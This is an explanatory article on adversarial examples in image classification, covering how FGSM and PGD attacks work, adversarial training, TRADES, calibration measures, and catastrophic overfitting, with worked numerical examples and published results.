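# Adversarial training of image classifiers, and the stability of an answer as a sign of confidence

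## What are adversarial examples, and how are robustness and confidence measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows two photographs of a bagel that look the same to a person, but a neural network labels the altered one a piano. Adversarial training defends against such inputs by repeatedly searching for the small changes that do the most damage and training the network on the altered images. A related idea is that a label deserves more confidence if it stays the same when the image is rotated slightly or given a little noise.

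### From pixels to a label

Computers store a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three brightness values (red, green and blue). Every value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels is therefore stored as 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

An image classifier turns those numbers into one raw score per class. The scores are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the classifier's answer. In a deep neural network the calculation runs through layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a table of adjustable numbers, the weights, and then applies a simple non-linear function, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. At the end a function named softmax converts the logits z into positive numbers that add up to one:

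p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a picture the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for frog. Softmax turns these into the probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Training uses a number called the loss to measure how bad an answer is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In this example, the loss is 0.17 if the picture shows a cat and 2.17 if it shows a dog. The back-propagation algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise with a small increase in each weight, and training then adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation also yields the gradient of the loss with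 respect to the input, which an attacker can use to change the pixels without changing the weights. For each of the 3,072 pixel values, it shows which direction (brighter or darker) would increase the loss, and how quickly.

### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image and a wrong label and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give that label, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. The method worked on every network and image they tried. They took randomly chosen pictures that AlexNet, then a leading network for photographs, had labelled correctly, and made it label them all "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065. Li and colleagues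 also credit Battista Biggio and colleagues, who published on the problem in 2013, with identifying it.

Two of the findings have shaped later work. The first is that chosen changes fool a network far more effectively than random ones. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images hardly readable, but the labels were still right about half the time. Chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 produced a wrong label every time. The second finding is that adversarial examples transfer between networks, so they are not just a quirk of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digits. Images made to fool one network fooled the other only 5.9% of the time, but when the researchers amplified the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the figure was 43%, compared with 2.7% for random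 noise of that size.

### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in rare "pockets" that lie close to nearly every image but that random sampling almost never hits. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler explanation, that the networks behave too much like linear functions, so the small effects of changing very many pixels add up.

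Take a classifier that computes one score, a weighted sum of the pixel values, and answers "cat" if the score is positive. An attacker may change each value by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to lower every value with a positive weight by ε and to raise every value with a negative weight by ε. The score then falls by

ε × Σ|w_i|

which is ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. With 3,072 pixel values, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255 (eight of the 255 brightness steps), the fall is 0.0314 × 30.72, or about 0.96. No single pixel changes visibly. A picture with a score of 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% probability of "cat", ends at −0.46 and 39%.

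Random changes of the same size have almost no effect on this classifier. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 8/255, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.0314 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The chosen change is about 55 times as effective. That ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with image size.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that they might be close enough to it near a given image for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method takes one step in the direction that the gradient indicates:

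altered image = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

A linear model that classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which the method raised to 99% with ε = 0.25. On a deep network that classified small colour photographs, the method produced an error rate of 87% with ε = 0.1 on a rescaled pixel range. Projected gradient descent (PGD), now the more common attack, repeats small steps of this kind and returns to the allowed region after each.

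The linear account also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since different networks that learn roughly the same weights would share their weak directions. But networks are not literally linear in the region around an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found many separate linear pieces between an image and its adversarial version. The directions that the fast gradient sign method picks cross more of these pieces than random directions do. It remains true that many small pushes in a consistent direction add up, and that a single gradient step is often enough to change the network's answer.

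### Norms, budgets and datasets

Researchers measure how much an image has been altered by taking a norm of δ, the list of changes to its pixel values. The l-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change. The l2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm of δ allowed in an attack.

Most published results use one of a few budgets on one of two datasets. CIFAR-10 has colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and airplanes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet has larger photographs, and its standard task is to sort them into 1,000 classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets the budgets at 8/255 (l-infinity) and 0.5 (l2) for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 (l-infinity) for ImageNet.

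A network that resists changes within one of the two CIFAR-10 budgets does not necessarily resist changes within the other, because the budgets permit different changes. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an l2 norm of about 1.74, far outside the l2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, that l2 budget allows a change of only about 2.3/255 per value, but an attacker may instead change a single value by half the brightness scale.

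Croce and colleagues take these thresholds from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same anywhere within the budget. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors then spot the altered images almost perfectly. On that evidence, the changes are "invisible" only to a person glancing at the picture. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient. A rotated picture of a frog, for example, may be far from the original in either norm and still obviously show a frog.

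### Accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every change within the budget, including no change at all.

Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, even for very small networks. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images the classifier still gets right. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right and an attack then flips 35 of those, the measured robust accuracy is 55%. A better attack might have flipped 45, so the measurement is only an upper bound on the true value. A badly chosen step size, or a network whose gradients give the attack no useful direction, makes a model look more robust than it is. For this reason, a robust accuracy means little without the attack and budget used to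 measure it, and the field settled on a common test, a set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Mathematical proofs give lower bounds, often well below the true value.

### Measures of confidence

The logit margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits, which is 2 in the cat example. The maximum softmax probability is the probability that the network assigns to the class it predicts, 0.844 in the same example. It is the usual measure of confidence, but it is often a poor estimate of the probability that the prediction is correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability.

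Calibration is the property that would make the number mean what it appears to mean. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it through frequencies: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Here is an invented case with 100 predictions and bins of width 0.2, where the two lowest bins are empty:

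| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 44 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.035 |

The ECE is 0.075. Confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, so this classifier is over-confident. Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of their day were also over-confident, and that they were more accurate but worse calibrated than older, smaller networks. But *VOLTA* (2026), in its survey of earlier work, lists Vision Transformers among the later designs that combine high accuracy with good calibration. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins, so *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) checks its results against two measures that don't use bins, the cross-entropy loss and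 the Brier score (the average squared error of the stated probabilities).

Confidence can have a low ECE and still be useless for finding mistakes. A classifier that is right 71% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.71 to every image has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't show which 29% of its answers are wrong. Researchers measure how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Here the positive cases are correct answers. If two correct answers have confidences of 0.95 and 0.70, and two wrong ones have 0.80 and 0.60, the correct answer has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5.

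A classifier's confidence can be a poor estimate of the probability that its answer is correct and still tend to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a CIFAR-10 network with an error rate of about 5%. Its average confidence in its wrong answers was 80%, but its confidence in correct answers was mostly higher, so the AUROC was 0.93.

### Correct, confident, stable, calibrated

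Discussions of robustness often fail to distinguish between correctness, confidence, stability and calibration. An answer is correct if it matches the true label, and confident if the network gives it a high probability. It is stable if it stays the same when the image changes a little. One simple measure is label stability, the share of perturbed copies of an image that receive the same label as the original. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, describe accuracy as agreement with the true label and consistency as the model's agreement with itself. Measuring consistency therefore doesn't require the true label. Calibration, unlike the other three, applies only to a collection of answers.

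A classifier can be stable, confident or well calibrated and still be wrong most of the time. For example, one that answers "frog" to every CIFAR-10 image with a confidence of just over 0.10 is perfectly stable, because no perturbation of any size changes its answer. It is also almost perfectly calibrated, because one test image in ten is a frog, but it is wrong on the other nine. Raising its stated confidence to 0.99 would make it badly calibrated without changing its stability or accuracy.

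Something similar is possible with a serious network if we divide all its logits by two. The highest logit stays the highest for every image and every perturbed copy, so correctness and stability don't change. But the logit margin halves, and confidence in the cat drops from 0.84 to 0.63. Guo and colleagues recommend a correction of this type called temperature scaling, which uses held-out images to choose a divisor that improves calibration.

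Adversarial examples are the standard case of a classifier being confident but wrong. In the attack on colour photographs by Goodfellow and colleagues, the network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Errors under attack can also come with low confidence. The same researchers tested a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs near a stored centre. It mislabelled 55% of the altered digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%. Wrong answers can also be stable. When Goodfellow and colleagues kept pushing a picture of a 4 further along the gradient direction, the wrong labels held over a wide range of ε.

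Stability also depends on how the perturbation is chosen. In the linear example, practically any number of random changes of 8/255 would leave the label of an input with a score of 0.5 unchanged, so its label stability under such noise would be 100%. Yet one deliberately chosen change of the same size flips the label. Robust accuracy counts an answer only if it is correct and remains correct under the chosen change, so stable wrong answers lower it just as right answers that flip do.

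## How does training on worst-case inputs work?

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images as they are, while adversarial training lowers the average of the highest loss that an attacker could cause by changing each image within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form:

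min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the weights, x an image, y its true label, L the loss and E the average over images. S is the set of allowed changes δ, for example all changes with an l-infinity norm of at most ε. The inner maximisation attacks the network with its weights fixed, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack.

Mądry and colleagues trace the formula to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1940s studied decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. Robust optimisation, the field that developed around such problems, looks for decisions that work for every value the uncertain data could take within a stated set. Two papers before theirs applied the idea to adversarial examples, but only with single-step attacks.

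If the inner maximum, which is the worst-case cross-entropy for an image, is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the correct class keeps more than half the probability under every allowed change, so no allowed attack can alter the predicted label. But the exact maximum, like exact robust accuracy, is impractical to compute for deep networks, so training uses the worst change that an attack finds.

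### The search for the worst change

The usual attack is PGD. It repeats one update, here written for the l-infinity norm:

δ ← clip( δ + α × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x, taken at x + δ) )

The step size is α, and "clip" limits every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, explain why the update uses only the sign of the gradient. The gradient at an unaltered image is typically too small for plain gradient steps to make much progress. Among all steps that change no pixel value by more than α, the one that raises the loss fastest changes every value by exactly α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Clipping is the projection in the attack's name, because it gives the allowed change closest to the one the step produced. With an l2 budget, the step is the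 gradient rescaled to length α, and the projection shrinks any δ longer than ε.

An invented picture with two pixels shows how this works. Let a and b be the changes to the two pixels, and suppose the classifier's score for the correct answer, "cat", is

score = 0.4 − 5a + 2b − 60ab

The classifier answers "cat" if the score is positive, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−score)). The attack has a budget of ε = 0.10 and a step size of α = 0.04. It starts from a random point in the allowed square and moves each pixel in the direction that lowers the score.

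| Stage | a | b | Score | Loss | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.51 | |
| Random start | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.322 | 0.55 | a up, b down |
| Step 1 | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.210 | 0.59 | a up, b up |
| Step 2 | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.018 | 0.68 | a up, b up |
| Step 3 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.180 | 0.79 | |

The third step would have taken a to 0.13, so the projection cut it back to 0.10. The third step also changed the answer. b first went down and then up because its best direction depends on a and reverses once a exceeds 0.033.

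The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the special case of a single step of size ε from the unaltered image. In this example, the step leads to a = 0.10 and b = −0.10, where the score is 0.30 and the picture is still classified as a cat. FGSM uses only the slope at the starting point, so it does not account for the reversal.

PGD has not reached the worst case either. It would need two more steps to get to a = b = 0.10, where the score is −0.50 and the loss is 0.97. From a worse starting point, a = −0.05 and b = −0.09, the attack moves to the opposite corner of the square. The score there is 0.10 and no small move lowers it, so the attack stops at a local maximum of the loss without changing the label.

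Local maxima seem to matter less on real networks than one might fear. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The changes it found were far apart, with angles between them close to 90 degrees, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they conceded that isolated maxima with higher loss might exist.

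### One training step

A training step with k steps of PGD goes as follows.

1. Take a small batch of training images with their labels, and draw a random δ within the budget for each image.
2. Hold the weights fixed and update every δ k times with the signed step and the clipping.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels, and move the weights in the direction that lowers it.
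4. Throw the altered images away and go on to the next batch.

Each time training returns to an image, the attack starts from a new random point and the model's weights have changed, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in using several random starts per image during training. For CIFAR-10, they used ε = 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. Together, these steps can cover 14/255, almost the full 16/255 width of the allowed range.

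Computing each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Ordinary training needs one such pair of passes per batch, while adversarial training needs k + 1. FGSM therefore needs two pairs, the CIFAR-10 recipe needs eight, and the recipe Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, needs 41. Researchers have since put much work into reducing this computation.

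FGSM made the first practical version of adversarial training possible. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to minimize the average of the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images. On MNIST, this cut a network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also slightly lowered the error rate on clean digits, but later training with stronger attacks on harder images did not have this benefit.

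### Danskin's theorem

Step 3 treats each δ as a constant, but the worst change depends on the weights. It is not obvious that we can ignore this dependence when computing the gradient.

A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s gives conditions under which one may. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one image and φ(θ) for its maximum over the allowed δ. Suppose that the set of allowed changes is closed and bounded, that the gradient of g with respect to θ exists and varies continuously, and that exactly one change δ* attains the maximum. Then

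gradient of φ at θ = gradient of g(θ, δ*) with respect to θ, holding δ* fixed

One can find the allowed change to the input, δ, that maximizes the loss, then hold δ fixed and take an ordinary gradient step on the weights. Holding δ fixed works because a small change in the weights shifts the worst δ only a little, and at a maximum no small allowed shift in δ raises the loss to first order.

Real networks meet only the condition on the allowed set. The common activation function that replaces negative values with zero has a kink, so the gradient is not continuous. Mądry and colleagues argued that training practically never lands on a kink. They also claimed, as a corollary of the theorem, that the worst change need not be unique, because the gradient at any of the worst changes gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss.

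That corollary is false. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) showed that a step based on an optimal adversarial example can raise the worst-case loss, however small the step. Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give a one-line counterexample. If the loss is wδ, where w is a single weight and δ lies between −1 and 1, the worst-case loss is |w|. At w = 0 every δ is equally bad. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and training moves w below zero, where the worst-case loss is higher. The proof of the corollary correctly shows that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient. Its error is the inference that the loss must therefore fall in the opposite direction, since |w| rises in both directions from zero.

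In that example, w = 0 was already the best weight, so no step could have lowered the worst-case loss. A step can also raise the worst-case loss when improvement is possible. Suppose two changes to the input tie for worst, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two weights are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A step against the first gradient lowers the first loss but raises the second, so the maximum of the two goes up. Lowering only the second weight would have reduced both losses. Latorre and colleagues proposed a method, Danskin's Descent Direction, that looks for directions that reduce the worst-case loss.

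How much this matters in practice is unclear. Cevher's slides show that attacks from different starting points typically end at different changes with similar losses, so near-ties are common. On CIFAR-10, the corrected method gained robustness faster in early training for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a common technique that rescales the values inside a network). But ordinary PGD training did better on networks with the usual activation function and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain why. For the networks people use, the case for the standard recipe therefore rests mostly on the observation that the loss on adversarial examples falls steadily during training.

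The other gap is that PGD finds the maximum only approximately, and Maini and colleagues note that the theorem then does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues partly address this by pointing out that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region of allowed changes, so the weight update still makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. But this gives little assurance about changes outside it. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a clearly suboptimal solution can give a misleading weight update, and observes that people generally stop the inner search early anyway. An incomplete search also underestimates the loss. In the two-pixel example, training would have used a loss of 0.79 when the true worst case was 0.97.

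Even with a perfect search, PGD could miss a change that produces the wrong label an attacker wants, because it maximises cross-entropy. With three or more classes, the change with the highest loss can leave the label correct. Suppose one change gives the correct class a probability of 0.34 and the two wrong classes 0.33 each. The loss is 1.08 and the label is still right. Another change gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.50. The label is now wrong, but the loss is only 0.80, so maximising cross-entropy would select the first change.

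*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives the attacker and the network different objectives. According to Cevher's slides, the attack takes each wrong class in turn and looks for the change to the image that most raises that class's logit relative to the correct class's. It keeps the change that gives the largest difference between the two logits, and the network then trains on the changed image with cross-entropy as usual. With ten classes, this means nine searches per image.

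### The exact solution for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier there is no need to search. Take logistic regression with labels y = +1 and y = −1, where the probability of +1 is σ(w·x + b) and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the answer is correct, and the loss is

log(1 + exp(−margin))

The loss depends only on the margin, so under an l-infinity budget the worst change is the one from the earlier linear example, δ = −y × ε × sign(w). It lowers the margin by ε times the l1 norm of w (the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁), and the worst-case loss is therefore

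log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − margin))

The formula Goodfellow and colleagues printed is correct only for y = +1. In the earlier example with 3,072 pixel values and weights of size 0.01, ε‖w‖₁ was 0.96, so the loss for the picture with a score of 0.5 rises from 0.47 to 0.95. Under an l2 budget, by the same argument, the score falls by ε times the ordinary length of w.

With the inner maximisation gone, there is a single function of the weights to minimise. Minimising it is not equivalent to alternating between an attack and a response to it. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that the alternation may never converge, even for a linear classifier on simple artificial data, although a robust solution exists. Goodfellow and colleagues had noted a related weakness of FGSM, which is that small changes to the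 weights leave the sign of the gradient the same almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot account for how the attack will change with the weights. Balcan and colleagues also study putting the exact worst-case change into the loss and minimising the result directly.

The term ε‖w‖₁ looks like l1 weight decay, a standard technique that adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep the weights small. The difference is where the term sits. Weight decay adds it outside the logarithm, so it pulls on the weights with the same force λ however well the classifier is doing. In adversarial training the term is inside, and the force on ‖w‖₁ from one image is

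ε × σ(ε‖w‖₁ − margin)

which is ε times the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label after the attack. With ε‖w‖₁ = 0.96, that probability is 0.61 for an image with a margin of 0.5 and 0.006 for one with a margin of 6. The pull is about 95 times weaker for the second image, which the attack barely threatens. Weight decay never lets up in this way, so Goodfellow and colleagues call it the more pessimistic of the two. Adversarial training has the opposite problem when a model is too simple to reach large margins. The penalty then stays on and makes a poor fit worse.

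Their experiments on MNIST fit this account. A deep network trained well on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25. With l1 weight decay on the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large, and the network's training error stayed above 5%. Smaller coefficients let the network learn but brought no benefit.

The contrast is less stark for linear models. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) returned to telling handwritten 3s from 7s and applied much stronger weight decay. With a test error of about 4%, the error under FGSM was still high, at 43% for l1 decay and 64% for l2 decay. It makes sense that l1 did better, since the l1 norm of the weights determines the damage from an l-infinity attack.

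### Attack strength and network size

Deep networks have no formula for the worst case, and the result depends on how strong the attack is. Mądry and colleagues showed this in experiments published in 2017. They used two network designs on CIFAR-10, one with layers ten times as wide as the other, and trained each separately on clean images, FGSM images and images from seven-step PGD. The table gives the accuracy of the six trained networks on clean test images and under three attacks with ε = 8/255.

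| Network | Trained on | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The networks trained on FGSM images do well against FGSM but fail against the stronger PGD attack. The wide network classified 95.1% of FGSM images correctly, a higher share than for clean images, but none of the PGD images. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces a very restricted set of changes, which the network learned to recognise. With smaller budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same changes as PGD, and FGSM is then a reasonable attack to train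 on.

The wider network was more accurate in every row of clean and PGD training. For the PGD-trained networks, the extra width added 7.9 percentage points on clean images but only 2.1 under the 20-step attack. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks learned to classify clean digits well, but when trained against PGD they gave every image the same label. This happened because separating the whole box of allowed changes around each image can take a much more complicated boundary than separating the images alone.

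With ε = 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a larger MNIST network reached 98.8% accuracy on clean digits. Its accuracy fell to 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps and one random start, and fell further to 89.3% under a stronger attack with 100 steps and 20 random starts.

This network was small enough to inspect, and its solution was very specific to MNIST. Only three of the 32 filters in its first layer did anything, and each had a single non-zero weight. They acted as thresholds, which ignore small changes to dark pixels. This works for digits because nearly all their pixels are black or white. When the researchers built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

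### TRADES

The min-max objective offers no direct way to choose between accuracy on clean images and robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a variant that does. They named it TRADES, and it starts from an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. The identity holds because an image fails the robust test if the classifier is wrong from the start or if an allowed change can make it wrong. In the earlier example, if no attack could flip more than the 35 images, the natural error is 10%, the boundary error 35% and the robust error 45%.

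Counting errors does not give useful gradients, so Zhang and colleagues replaced each part with a smooth loss:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term is ordinary training on the clean image x, where f(x) is the network's output. The second is a penalty on how far an allowed change, from x to x′, can move that output. For two classes they proved that a loss of this form bounds the robust error from above, and that no bound of its kind could be tighter in general. They describe the extension to more classes as a heuristic. The penalty there is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities p differs from another set q:

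KL = Σ_k p_k × log(p_k / q_k)

The picture from the first section has probabilities of 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for frog. If an attack shifts them to 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, the KL divergence is 0.21. If the picture shows a cat, the clean loss is 0.17, so the total loss is 0.38 with 1/λ = 1 and 1.44 with 1/λ = 6. In the second case, the penalty causes nearly all of the change in the weights.

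The penalty does not use the true label, so it also works on unlabelled images. If the network calls a clean picture of a dog a cat, the penalty pushes its predictions for the altered copies towards "cat" as well, and only the first term pushes towards "dog". The min-max objective, by contrast, always pushes predictions for altered images towards the true label.

TRADES changes the training loop slightly by starting the PGD search from the image plus a very small amount of random noise. At x′ = x, the two outputs are identical and the penalty is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and PGD could not move from that point.

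In TRADES, the weight 1/λ sets how much clean accuracy to give up for stability. In an artificial example, a line is divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on clean inputs, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, and no attack can make it worse, so its robust error is 50%. A very small weight leads TRADES to the first classifier, and a very large weight leads it to the second.

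Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on CIFAR-10 with a medium-sized network, a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and a 20-step PGD attack:

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The trade-off between robust and clean accuracy gets worse as the weight grows. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and reduces clean accuracy by 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by 6 points and reduces clean accuracy by 5. On MNIST, which is an easier task, clean accuracy hardly changed.

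Using a larger network of the same design that Mądry and colleagues had used, TRADES with 1/λ = 6 reached a robust accuracy of 56.6% and a clean accuracy of 84.9%. Under an attack with the same settings, the earlier method had a robust accuracy of 47.0% and a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With 1/λ = 1, TRADES did better on both measures, at 49.1% and 88.6%, so its advantage does not come only from accepting more errors on clean images. Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered the 56.6% robust accuracy by only 0.2 points. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which the attackers could see only the labels that a network returned.

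The KL penalty works less well when there are many classes. *THAT* (2021) points out that the penalty sums over every class, so most of its value then comes from near-zero probabilities that have little effect on which label the classifier chooses. The paper replaces the KL divergence with a comparison of the network's internal features for the clean and altered images, which gives the most weight to the largest entries.

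## What goes wrong in adversarial training, and what do more data and compute repair?

Adversarial training with a single-step attack takes much less computation than with PGD, but the network can lose all its robustness to PGD within one epoch (one pass through the training images), a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Training with many PGD steps has a slower problem, robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls while the training loss keeps improving. Extra training images raise the peak and reduce the later fall, but large further gains would take an impractical amount of computation.

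### Training with a single attack step

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) returned to FGSM but gave it a random start, which makes it PGD with a single step. The paper compared this with "free" adversarial training, a 2019 method that repeats every batch several times and uses each backward pass to update both the attack and the weights. The table gives the paper's CIFAR-10 results with ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy is measured against PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts.

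| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the unaltered image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| "Free" training, 8 repeats | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM with a random start is as effective as PGD training. That is true compared with the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD, but the best FGSM run was 4.6 points worse than the PGD run in the same table. Most of the time saved came from two general techniques rather than from FGSM's single step. Half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate (the size of the weight updates) that rises and then falls once cut PGD training from 4,966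 minutes to 69 on the same hardware. With these techniques, reaching 45% robust accuracy took 17 minutes with PGD and 6 with FGSM.

Single-step training also works on larger images and in the l2 norm. On ImageNet with a budget of 2/255, FGSM training reached 43.4% robust accuracy in 12 hours, and free training reached 43.3% in 52 hours. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (Goodwin, Brown and Helus, 2020) used single-step training with an l2 budget on CIFAR-10. Single-step training took 2.9 hours, seven-step training took 9.1, and ordinary training took 1.2. The single-step network was more accurate under small attacks and less accurate under large ones.

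### Catastrophic overfitting

Two of the FGSM runs in the table ended with no robustness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded this kind of failure in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around epoch 23 of an FGSM run, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so the FGSM results alone would have shown a large improvement.

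Wong and colleagues thought that FGSM failed because it trains the network on too narrow a set of changes, and that a random start helps by adding variety. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every pixel change forced to exactly −ε or +ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so a lack of variety was not the cause. They argue that the random start helps by making the total change shorter. Clipping cuts off part of the step, so a step of 10/255 from a random start has about the same average length as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. The network is closer to linear over shorter distances, so a single gradient predicts the effect of a change more accurately. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.4%, close to the random-start version's 45.6%.

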